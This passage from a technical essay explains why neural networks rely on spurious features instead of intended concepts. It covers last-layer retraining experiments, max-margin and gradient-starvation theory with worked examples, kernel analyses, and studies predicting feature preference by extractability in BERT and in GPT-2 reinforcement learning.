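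In those networks the hard feature was also difficult to recover from the last hidden layer. Hermann and Lampinen gave the decoders a hidden layer and 2,048 examples, eight times as many as the original networks had. Accuracy still fell sharply as the easy feature became more predictive, and the nonlinear decoders did only slightly better than linear ones. A decoder could still read individual entries of the list with about 80% accuracy, so the layer retained some of the information needed to compute the hard feature, but the network hadn't combined it.

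The hard feature wasn't decodable before training, so it would be misleading to say that these networks erased it. The easy feature was already decodable then, with about 75% accuracy, and it seems to have removed most of the pressure to learn the hard one.

Another of their experiments does show a network losing information. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, from scratch on 4,900 pictures in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. Training made colour almost perfectly decodable, but in two of the three layers they tested it left shape less decodable than in an untrained AlexNet, though still above chance.

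Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit with two-part images called Dominoes. The spurious feature is the top half, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determines the intended label and, depending on the version, shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a photograph of a car or a truck. They trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on each version. When the top digit was 100% correlated with the label, all three networks used the digit to predict the label and scored 0% in the worst group.

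Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer on balanced images to find out how much the networks had still learned about the bottom half. They compared these networks with a baseline trained only on the top digits. The baseline never saw a bottom half during training, so it shows how much a new last layer can decode from general-purpose image features.

| Bottom half | Network trained on both halves, 100% correlation | Baseline trained on top digits only |
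|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 99% | 92.5% |
| Coat or dress | similar to baseline | 92.1% |
| Car or truck | similar to baseline | 61.4% |

For the 7s and 9s, confounded training taught the network something about the intended concept, though none of it showed in the network's answers. For coats and dresses, the bottom half was easy to decode, but decoding it from a network that had never trained on clothes was almost as accurate, so high decodability alone would have been misleading. For cars and trucks, decoding from the representation was little better than guessing.

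A few counterexamples changed this. When the correlation was 99%, a new last layer could recover the bottom half of all three kinds of image almost as well as a network trained on that half alone.

### When a new output layer isn't enough

Training data can also give language models flawed features that replacing the output layer can't fix. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers, the networks behind modern language models, on artificial text. Each sequence contained a "fact", a pair of symbols that always go together, inside one of ten templates. The template determined the surrounding symbols and the positions of the fact's two parts. There were 100 facts, and the test was whether a model could complete a fact in a template where it had never seen that fact.

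In the low-diversity training set, each fact appeared in only one template. The models learned these combinations of fact and template perfectly but failed on new ones when the position of the facts varied between templates. Behnia and colleagues then retrained only the output layer on high-diversity data, in which each fact appeared in nine of the ten templates. Performance barely improved, which suggests that the problem was in the representation itself.

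This is only loosely comparable to Waterbirds. The transformers had four layers and were trained from scratch, and their output layer predicted one of many symbols instead of one of two classes. But low diversity is a form of confounding, because each fact appears in training only with its template.

The new classifier may still use the spurious feature when last-layer retraining raises the worst-group score. Le and colleagues tested this on images of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions. Their balanced set had 240 images, 60 for each combination of diagnosis and patch.

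| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues then looked at heat maps of where individual units in the representation respond. Some units responded to the lesion and others to the patch. A third kind responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. The new last layer kept some of these mixed units. It can only change a unit's weight, so it can't keep the unit's response to lesions and drop its response to patches. Le and colleagues caution that such heat maps may be inaccurate.

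The accuracy figures also suggest that patches still matter after retraining. If the classifier ignored them, it should do about equally well with and without a patch, but it does much better on both benign and malignant lesions when a patch is present. One possible reason is that only the malignant images have pasted patches, so a classifier that can tell pasted patches from real ones would do well in both patched groups. If so, the balanced set introduced a new spurious feature.

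### Fine-tuning can damage good features

A pretrained model may already encode the intended concept well, and fine-tuning may then degrade that encoding. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probes on ten datasets. On average, fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate on test data like the training data, but about 7 points less accurate on data from a different source.

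A two-layer linear model shows how this can happen. Let the pretrained layer be a matrix $B$ and the last layer a vector $v$, so that the output is $v \cdot Bx$. For training examples $x_i$, with $r_i$ the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, the gradient for the pretrained layer is

$$\nabla_B = v \sum_i r_i x_i^{\top}.$$

This update changes the features of the training inputs but not those of any input perpendicular to every $x_i$. The last layer $v$ adjusts to the changed features, which leaves it mismatched with the unchanged ones. The mismatch is worst when $v$ starts out random, because the early errors are large and training changes $B$ to compensate. Kumar and colleagues reduced this mismatch by fitting the last layer before fine-tuning, which was about 10 points more accurate on the shifted data than ordinary fine-tuning.

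Their datasets mostly involve changes of source, such as photographs versus sketches, rather than a spurious feature that competes with a known intended one. On Waterbirds and CelebA, last-layer retraining worked better after fine-tuning than before, so fine-tuning improved the features on balance.

Behnia and colleagues saw damage more directly. They froze the features of a transformer trained on high-diversity data and trained a new output layer on the low-diversity data. The model generalised perfectly to new combinations of facts and templates. When they let the rest of the network train on the low-diversity data too, so that the features could change, performance fell.

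### Can confounded labels select a feature that is there?

Successful decoding with balanced labels proves that some set of weights reads the intended concept from the representation. It doesn't prove that training on confounded labels would find those weights. Suppose a representation has one entry $u$ for the bird and another $v$ for the background, each either +1 or −1. On a fully confounded training set $u = v$ for every image, so for any number $a$,

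$$a u + (1 - a) v = u.$$

Each training image gets the same score whether the last layer uses only the bird ($a = 1$), only the background ($a = 0$) or any mixture of the two. On a conflict case $v = -u$, and the score becomes $(2a - 1)u$, which has the correct sign only if $a$ is above one half. The bird is perfectly decodable here, but the labels don't constrain $a$, so something else about training has to determine it, as the next section discusses.

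In a balanced set, half of the images are conflict cases, so any $a$ below one half misclassifies half of the data. The 532 balanced Waterbirds images include 266 conflict cases, more than the 240 in the whole training set. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so someone labelling random images from the same source would have to label about 11,400 to find the 133 in the balanced set.

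Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether the benefit comes from these better labels or from retraining itself. Other researchers had reported improvements even when the retraining data were as skewed as the training data, which would mean confounded labels are sometimes enough. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both stages from 0.05 (about the ratio in Waterbirds) to 1. They compared each retrained network with one trained on all the data in a single stage.

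Retraining gave significant improvements only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training set, and it reduced worst-group accuracy when they were less balanced. On each of the four benchmarks, retraining with the usual group ratios and no class rebalancing either reduced worst-group accuracy or made no clear difference. Hill and colleagues trace much of the earlier "free" improvement to hidden rebalancing. On Waterbirds, for instance, the earlier experiments retrained on validation data, which contain far more conflict cases than the training data.

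The same skewed labels can still give a better classifier if the representation is rescaled. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) applied *whitening*, which removes the correlations between activations and rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening needs no group labels and, unlike last-layer retraining on balanced data, no extra conflict cases. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and fitted linear probes to its activations. Whitening the activations first raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

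The probes had access to the same information in both cases, so decodability can't explain the improvement. Whitening changed which features a probe could use with small weights. But the Waterbirds labels still included the usual 5% of counterexamples, so this experiment doesn't show that whitening would get a probe to use the bird if the labels were fully confounded. Holstege and colleagues also point out that whitening helps only if the spurious feature varies more than the intended one, and they suggest that this may not be true of negation words in MultiNLI.

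## Why does training settle on the more salient feature?

Any mixture of the intended concept and the spurious feature can fit fully confounded labels, but ordinary training tends to find one with small weights. A feature that changes the activations a lot needs only a small weight to separate the classes, so the feature that changes them more contributes most of the score.

### A worked example

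Suppose a representation has only two entries,

$$\varphi = (a s,\; b c).$$

Here $s$ is the spurious feature and $c$ is the intended concept, each either +1 or −1. Their sizes in the representation are the positive numbers $a$ and $b$, respectively. Salience here therefore means the size of the activation difference. In a fully confounded training set, $s$ and $c$ both equal the label $y$ on every example.

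A linear classifier with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ gives an input the score $w_1 a s + w_2 b c$. The *margin* on an example is its score multiplied by its label, which is positive when the classifier is right. Every training example here has the same margin, $a w_1 + b w_2$. The smallest weight vector that makes this margin 1 is

$$w = \frac{(a,\; b)}{a^2 + b^2},$$

because the shortest vector with a given dot product with $(a, b)$ points in the same direction as $(a, b)$. On a conflict case with $s = +1$ and $c = -1$, the score is

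$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

The score in the conflict case is positive whenever $a > b$, so the classifier follows the larger feature. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the weights are (0.3, 0.1) and the score is 0.8 in favour of the spurious feature. The larger feature has both the larger activation and the larger weight, so the sizes enter as squares, and a feature three times as large has nine times the influence.

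Gradient descent reaches this direction even without a penalty on large weights. Each step adds a multiple of $y\varphi$ for each training example, and here $y\varphi = (a, b)$ for every example. Weights that start at zero therefore stay on the line through the origin and $(a, b)$, no matter when training stops, for any loss that depends only on the margin.

If the weights start somewhere else, the part of the starting vector perpendicular to $(a, b)$ never changes. In the example, that part can reverse the result at margin 1 only if it favours the intended concept and is longer than 0.42, which is more than the length of the fitted weights (0.32). If $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, a tiny perpendicular part is enough, which is one way the random seed can affect the result.

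For any data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent with the usual losses converges to the direction of the *max-margin* solution, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. *Position* (2026) credits the proof for linear models to Soudry and colleagues (2018) and notes that Lyu and Li (2020) extended it to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of that number.

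The same formula follows from class averages, without assuming that each feature has its own entry. Let the average representation shift by a vector $\pm u$ with the spurious feature and by $\pm v$ with the intended concept. In fully confounded data, one class averages $u + v$ from the midpoint and the other $-(u + v)$. A simple classifier, and approximately a strongly regularised logistic regression, scores inputs along the line between these averages. A typical conflict case lies at $u - v$, so its score is proportional to

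$$(u + v) \cdot (u - v) = \lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2.$$

The cross terms in $(u + v) \cdot (u - v)$ cancel, so the longer vector determines the sign of the product even if $u$ and $v$ overlap. For instance, $u = (3, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ have lengths 3 and 1, and the product is 8, as it would be for perpendicular vectors of the same lengths. The argument assumes that the two shifts add, which is only roughly true of real activations. Whitening can help a probe because it changes the lengths.

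### One counterexample, and how a classifier can memorise it

Now add a single counterexample with $s = -1$, $c = +1$ and the label +1, so that its representation is (−3, 1). The weights must satisfy both

$$3w_1 + w_2 \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad -3w_1 + w_2 \ge 1.$$

Adding the two conditions gives $w_2 \ge 1$, and the smallest solution is (0, 1), which uses only the intended concept. The length of the weight vector rises from 0.32 to 1 because the classifier now has to rely on the smaller feature.

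With 19 ordinary examples and one counterexample, roughly the Waterbirds ratio, the first training step from zero weights moves them in the direction (2.7, 1), so the classifier still follows the spurious feature. The counterexample dominates the weight updates only later, once the classifier fits the ordinary examples well.

Real representations have thousands of entries, and every image has peculiarities, such as an unusual branch or patch of light. Suppose the counterexample also has an activation of size 3 in a private direction, which no other input shares, so its representation is (−3, 1, 3). The ordinary examples remain (3, 1, 0). The smallest weights with margin 1 are now about 0.21 on the spurious feature, 0.36 on the intended concept and 0.43 on the private direction. Their length is 0.60, compared with 1 for the solution (0, 1).

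The classifier labels the counterexample correctly, but mostly by using a direction private to that image. A new conflict case lacks that direction and scores 0.29 in favour of the spurious feature. The result depends on how large the private direction is.

| Size of private direction | Weight on spurious feature | Weight on intended concept | Score of a new conflict case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 (intended) |
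| 1 | 0.07 | 0.80 | −0.61 (intended) |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.53 | −0.05 (intended) |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.36 | +0.29 (spurious) |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.13 | +0.74 (spurious) |

The changeover comes at a size of about 2.1. With $k$ counterexamples, each with its own private direction of size $r$, the same calculation holds with $r^2/k$ in place of $r^2$. If the private directions have size 3, two counterexamples give an exact tie, and with three the intended concept wins, because memorising needs more weight for every exception while the intended concept covers them all at once.

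These figures leave out the private directions in the ordinary examples, which have little effect when there are many ordinary examples. If there are 19, each with a private direction of size 3, the score of a new conflict case falls only from 0.29 to 0.23.

### Why larger models can do worse

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a more general version of this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). An *overparameterised* model has enough adjustable weights to fit every training example, including the exceptions. In their linear model, the spurious and intended features have the same average size, but the intended one is much noisier. The inputs also contain many noise entries, which the model can use to memorise individual examples. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, while one that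 uses the intended feature has to memorise a constant share of the whole training set, which takes larger weights.

When the minority is small enough, the max-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. Without the noise entries, a classifier trained to give all groups equal weight gets less than a quarter wrong under similar conditions. The proof requires an extreme imbalance, at most one minority example in 2,001, but the effect also appears in experiments with much milder imbalances.

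On Waterbirds, "An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" trained logistic regressions on random combinations of activations from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, weighting each group equally in the loss. With 90 combinations, the classifier couldn't fit all the training images, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.4%. Classifiers large enough to fit them all reached 57.6% at best. On CelebA, the paper varied the width of a ResNet-10. The narrowest network reached 74.4% in its worst group, while networks that fitted every training example scored below 40%.

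Giving the counterexamples more weight in the loss didn't prevent this, and the worked example shows why. The max-margin solution depends only on which examples must have a margin of at least 1, and multiplying an example's loss by 100 doesn't change that set.

Discarding majority examples did work. A large network trained on a group-balanced 3.4% of CelebA reached 84.9% accuracy in its worst group. In the worked example, if all examples have private directions of equal size and there are as many counterexamples as ordinary examples, the weight on the spurious feature is exactly zero. Using that feature would reduce the memorisation needed for one group by as much as it would increase it for the other.

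This helps explain why the network in the original Waterbirds experiments fitted all 240 counterexamples and still did badly on new ones. But Sagawa and colleagues found that, without the extra weight on minority groups, both small and large models had poor worst-group accuracy, since a small model can leave the exceptions misclassified.

### When training changes the features

The explanation so far assumes that the features are fixed, as they are for a linear probe. Fine-tuning changes the features, and one that the network learns early can hinder the learning of others.

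The standard loss for two classes is the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ for an example with margin $m$. An example's pull on the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}},$$

which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the spurious feature gives an example a large margin, that example contributes almost nothing to further learning, even if the network has hardly begun to learn the intended concept from it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect, in a setting where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones.

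*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The worked example meets this definition because, with $b = 1$, the intended concept's share of the score, $b^2/(a^2 + b^2)$, falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as $a$ rises from 1 to 3. Pezeshki and colleagues proved a similar result for two interacting features of unequal strength. Their proof treats the network as linear in its weights, an approximation that suits very wide networks.

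The gap between the weights can widen if the features change during training. Suppose each weight in the worked example is the square of a trainable number, as in a very simple two-layer network, and both weights start at 0.01. Each weight grows in proportion to its size, so both grow exponentially, but the spurious feature's exponent is three times as large. When the margin reaches 1, the weights are about 0.32 and 0.03, a ratio of ten to one instead of three to one. An example where the two features conflict scores 0.94 instead of 0.8.

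LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that something like this happens in a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The network's inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The intended concept is whether the first two entries differ, and the spurious feature is the third entry. All entries are the same size, so the spurious feature is more salient only because it's simpler. It depends on one entry, whereas the intended concept depends on a combination of two.

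Training has two main phases. In the first, the spurious feature grows exponentially and overtakes all others. In the second, once the majority examples have large margins, learning slows and the intended concept stays suppressed. As the lists get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the intended concept if the spurious feature were absent. If the same thing happened in a real network, last-layer retraining would have little to recover.

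The theorem assumes that the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the lists get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the intended concept too, while keeping the spurious feature in a separate part of its structure.

Counterexamples probably explain why some models later move from the spurious feature to the intended concept. Under logistic loss, if the spurious feature gives ordinary examples a margin of 5 and counterexamples a margin of −5, each counterexample pulls on the weights 148 times as strongly as an ordinary example. Even with 19 ordinary examples per counterexample, the counterexamples' total pull is almost eight times that of the ordinary examples. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that this stronger pull can redirect capable models towards the intended concept once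 they have fully learned the spurious feature. But it can also lead models to memorise the counterexamples, if features unique to each one are easier to use than the intended concept.

The optimisation method matters as well. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained on artificial data with plain stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on a simple spurious feature. Networks trained with Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, learned more of a complex intended one. In the worked example, Adam would at first increase both weights by about the same amount. With equal weights, a conflict case scores 0.5 instead of 0.8, so the bias is weaker but in the same direction. (This benefit depends on each feature having its own weight, which is rarely the case in a real representation.)

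### Is the preference for large margins to blame?

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy called *spectral decoupling*, which penalizes the square of the network's outputs. The penalty discourages very confident answers, so examples still have some influence on training after the network has learned the easiest feature.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on the task of separating handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with the digits coloured red or green. Colour matched the label 80–90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test and one with the penalty scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The penalised network still used colour when shown blank coloured images, so the improvement came from also learning the digits' shapes. The researchers tuned the settings on the test condition, which they acknowledge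 isn't generally possible.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) agree that the penalty works but dispute the explanation. They attribute the shortcut to training's tendency to maximise the smallest margin, which allows very unequal margins on other examples. Their linear task has an intended feature of size 1 that always matches the label, a spurious feature of size 10 that matches it 90% of the time, and 298 noise entries. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples fitted all of them but scored below 40% when the spurious correlation was reversed. It had used the spurious feature for most examples and the noise to fit the exceptions.

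This classifier had 300 weights for 1,000 examples, so a model doesn't have to be overparameterised to memorise its counterexamples. Both features are linear, so the result also can't come from one being nonlinear and harder to compute. Puli and colleagues add that the task violates an assumption in Pezeshki and colleagues' proof, although spectral decoupling still helps.

They also proved that if there are more examples than weights, a classifier with the same margin on every example must use only the intended feature. They designed three new losses that encourage equal margins, and count spectral decoupling as a fourth. Over two seeds, these losses raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA. These accuracies are still well below the 92.9% and 88.3% from last-layer retraining on balanced data.

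Equal margins don't ensure that a model learns the intended concept if it can memorise training examples. In the worked example with a private direction of size 3, the smallest solution gives every training example a margin of exactly 1 but still follows the spurious feature on new conflict cases. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that an overparameterised model has many equal-margin solutions, and in their image and text experiments they relied partly on weight decay to choose among them.

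This dispute hardly matters when the labels are fully confounded. In the worked example, every classifier that fits the labels has equal margins across the training examples, and every loss that depends on the margin moves the weights along the same line. Changing the loss could change the outcome only if the features disagreed on some training examples.

### What kernels add

A *kernel* is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. The *neural tangent kernel* measures similarity by how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on the other. For a linear classifier, this is the dot product of the two inputs' representations. In the worked example, an ordinary positive example has a kernel value of 10 with itself and 8 with the conflict case (3, −1). Training on the ordinary example until its score rises by 1 therefore raises the conflict case's score by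 0.8, the score found above.

An *eigenfunction* of a kernel is a pattern of outputs over all inputs that the kernel only rescales, by a factor called the *eigenvalue*. If a network's remaining errors follow this pattern, training shrinks them all at the same rate, which is proportional to the eigenvalue. Under squared-error loss, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta \lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the training time.

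If the four combinations of $s$ and $c$ in the worked example were equally common, the spurious feature and the intended concept would both be eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. When a classifier trained on labels defined by the spurious feature had reduced its error to 1% of its starting value, a classifier learning the intended concept would still have 60% of its error left.

Fully confounded data give a different result. There is only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue,

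$$\frac{9s + c}{10},$$

so training can only learn the two features together, in this fixed ratio.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used these tools to study imbalanced data with some counterexamples. They modelled the inputs as clusters, with most examples in clusters where the spurious feature matches the label. In a linear network, features that correspond to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also have more influence after training. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, the weight for a cluster with share $\pi_k$ of the data and centre $\mu_k$ has the size

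$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 47.5% of the data each and two with 2.5% each, all with centres of length 1. If the variance is 0.5, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, about ten to one. With a variance of 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.71. So the majority dominates only if the examples within each cluster are spread out.

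This result is for squared-error loss, which penalises scores above 1 as well as below it and so doesn't maximise margins. Lim and colleagues also show that strengthening the spectral decoupling penalty moves the decision boundary towards the one squared-error loss produces. They conclude that margin maximisation isn't the only cause of reliance on spurious features, which seems right.

Lim and colleagues' evidence from real networks is weaker. In a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on spurious features matched the kernel's leading eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. But they had chosen those labels by looking at what the trained network predicted, so the match helps explain the outcome only after the fact.

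### Predictivity and availability

A model may rely on a feature because it predicts the labels well or because it is easy to extract from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties *predictivity* and *availability*. They measure predictivity as the share of examples on which the feature gives the right label. In a fully confounded training set, the spurious feature and the intended concept both have a predictivity of 100%, so only availability can distinguish them.

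Availability is harder to define than predictivity. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists rival definitions of a simple feature, including one that a linear probe can decode before training, one that a smaller network can learn, and one with a short description. It also depends on the architecture. In Paren's experiments on artificial data, small transformers coped better with noisy features, while plain multi-layer networks were better at learning complex ones. (The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, so architecture may not be the only reason.)

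Hermann and colleagues used artificial data to vary how predictive and how available a feature was, independently of each other. Each input combined two features with normally distributed values, and they controlled availability by multiplying one feature by a constant. They trained models on 3,200 examples and compared each model's reliance on the spurious feature with that of the statistically best classifier. Deep networks relied too much on the more available feature, sometimes even when it was less predictive, while linear models were nearly unbiased.

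This result differs from the worked example, in which a linear classifier follows the larger feature, because the data are different. Hermann and colleagues' classes overlap, and the intended feature has a predictivity of only 90%. When the spurious feature is equally predictive, the two features disagree on about 12% of the examples, or nearly 400 of the 3,200. No linear classifier can label every example correctly, so one particular balance between the features gives the lowest loss. If a feature becomes 64 times as large, the best weight on it becomes 64 times smaller, and the predictions stay the same. The inputs also contain no noise beyond the two features that a linear model could use to memorise examples.

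When labels are fully confounded, the two features agree on every labeled example, so the labels can't determine how much the classifier relies on each. That depends instead on the size of the weights each feature requires. In this case, multiplying a feature by 64 changes how much the classifier relies on it, because the classifier can use it with a smaller weight.

Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased, but these networks can still depend on a feature's scale. The theorem defines bias by whether rescaling a feature changes the pattern of a network's predictions, using a kernel approximation that assumes little variation within classes. In that approximation a linear network has a single eigenfunction, so the pattern can't change. That eigenfunction still weights each feature by its size. If the features are equally predictive, it gives a conflict case the score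 $(a^2 - b^2)/(a^2 + b^2)$, as in the worked example.

The same theory does predict a bias for ReLU networks. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's size and $\mu$ increases with its predictivity. A spurious feature with 70% predictivity would outweigh an intended one with 90% if it were more than about 2.4 times as large. The theory relies on several approximations, and the bias appears only in a ninth-order term, so it's better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its strength.

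Experiments on images found an effect in the same direction. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 800 to 1,200 Waterbirds images in which bird type matched the label 99% of the time. The networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, removed parts of the background or added noise to the background, even though both features predicted the label as well as before.

They repeated this with a pretrained ResNet-50, froze the network and trained only a new last layer. These changes to the background again affected how much the classifier relied on the bird. The classifier is linear, but it has 2,048 activations for at most 1,200 images, so it can fit every label in many ways. This makes the experiment much closer to training on a few labels than the one using 3,200 examples with two features.

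## Can the winning feature be predicted before training?

If salience decides which of two features a model learns when both fit the labels, measuring their salience before training should predict the winner. In controlled experiments on language models, a single strength score per feature predicts the winner in more than nine out of ten contests between two features. The predictions are less accurate when the two features are nearly equal in strength or when more than two compete, and measuring strength usually requires examples where the features indicate different labels.

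### Extractability as description length

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to reconcile two findings about models such as BERT. Probes can decode grammatical structure from the models' representations with high accuracy, yet after fine-tuning the models often rely on cues such as word overlap instead. Lovering and colleagues suspected that the representations encode both kinds of feature but that the model can extract one more easily than the other.

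They call this property *extractability* and measure it by *minimum description length* (MDL), using a method from Voita and Titov (2020). In this method, a hypothetical sender and receiver have the same list of sentences, but only the sender knows which ones have the feature.

1. The sender transmits the labels of a small first block of sentences, at one bit per label.
2. Both sides train the same classifier on all the labels transmitted so far.
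3. The sender uses the classifier's predictions to compress the labels of the next, larger block. A label to which the classifier gives probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

With $n_1$ labels in the first block, $B$ blocks in total and $p_{i-1}$ for the classifier trained on the first $i-1$ blocks, the total cost is

$$\text{MDL} = n_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{B} \; \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{block } i} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y \mid x).$$

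A label takes about 0.014 bits to transmit if the classifier gives it a probability of 99%, 1 bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. The labels for a feature that the classifier learns from a few dozen sentences therefore take fewer bits in total than the labels for one that it needs thousands of sentences to learn, even if the final classifier is just as accurate on both.

Salience here means how quickly a feature is learned. The classifier in step 2 is the whole pretrained model, and all its weights can change, so a feature can be highly extractable without being linearly decodable. Lovering and colleagues compare two features by dividing the description length of the spurious feature by that of the intended concept. A ratio above 1 means the intended concept is easier to extract.

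### How many counterexamples a model needs

Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one task, the intended concept is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes a counterexample, which is ungrammatical but still has a singular noun before the verb.

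They built 20 such pairs of features. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither, so the two features were fully confounded. They then replaced 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the sentences (2 to 1,000 sentences) with counterexamples. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model made almost no errors (an F-score above 0.99) on a test set that included conflict cases.

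The table gives the rank correlation between this share and the ratio of description lengths. A negative number means models needed fewer counterexamples when the intended concept was relatively easy to extract.

| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

When the intended concept was easier to learn than the spurious feature, the models tended to learn it without any counterexamples. When it was much harder, they kept using the spurious feature until counterexamples made up a large part of the training set. BERT and T5 could learn every intended concept with over 99% accuracy when no spurious feature competed with it, so their failures weren't due to an inability to learn the concepts.

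Twenty pairs give only rough estimates. For GPT-2, a 95% interval around the correlation of −0.50 runs from about −0.1 to −0.8. For BERT and RoBERTa, the spurious feature's description length alone has correlations of −0.71 and −0.73, so taking the difficulty of the intended concept into account adds little to the prediction.

The same pattern is more extreme in an artificial task. Lovering and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on 200,000 lists of ten numbers, with "contains a 2" as the spurious feature. When the intended concept was "contains a 1", which is about equally easy, 200 counterexamples were enough to remove all errors. When the intended concept was "the first number equals the last", whose description length is about a thousand times that of the spurious feature, the network failed even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

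Lovering and colleagues note that these correlations don't establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature. To test this, they suggest first training a model on another task to make a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model becomes more likely to use it.

The extractability of the intended concept was measured by training a classifier to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the spurious one, which are counterexamples. Anyone who can make this measurement already has some of the labels that would make the training set less ambiguous, so the method is better for estimating how many counterexamples a task needs than for doing without them.

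### The same tendency in reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune language models by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes text, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether extractability also matters in this kind of training.

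GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews, which had short prefixes that carried the two features. It earned reward for a positive tone if the prompt had the intended feature and for a negative tone if it didn't. A separate sentiment classifier judged the tone. The training set had 24,576 prompts. Counterexamples were prompts with the spurious feature but not the intended one. The last column gives the share of counterexamples in the training set that GPT-2 needed to earn high reward on new counterexamples.

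| Intended feature | Spurious feature | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, after any hash sign | Hash sign | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign, before any hash sign | Hash sign | 1.58 | none |
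| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | none |

The top and bottom rows use the same two features with their roles swapped. GPT-2 learned the intended feature from fully confounded prompts when that feature was the hyphen, but needed about 12,300 counterexamples when it was the number of spaces.

Even then the model hadn't really learned to count spaces. With half the prompts as counterexamples, only a quarter of the training set has the intended feature, so a model that always writes negative text gets the tone right 75% of the time. Cruz and colleagues saw reward drop sharply on prompts with both features, and they suggest that GPT-2 had learned to always write negative text.

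The training data contained no prompts with the intended feature but not the spurious one. On most of the harder tasks, GPT-2 did poorly on such prompts no matter how many counterexamples the training data included. As with the squares and circles, a single kind of counterexample doesn't rule out a rule that requires both features.

The experiment used one small model on six tasks and tested one pair of features at a time. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature. They got similar results with a larger GPT-2 and with a reward based on toxicity instead of sentiment.

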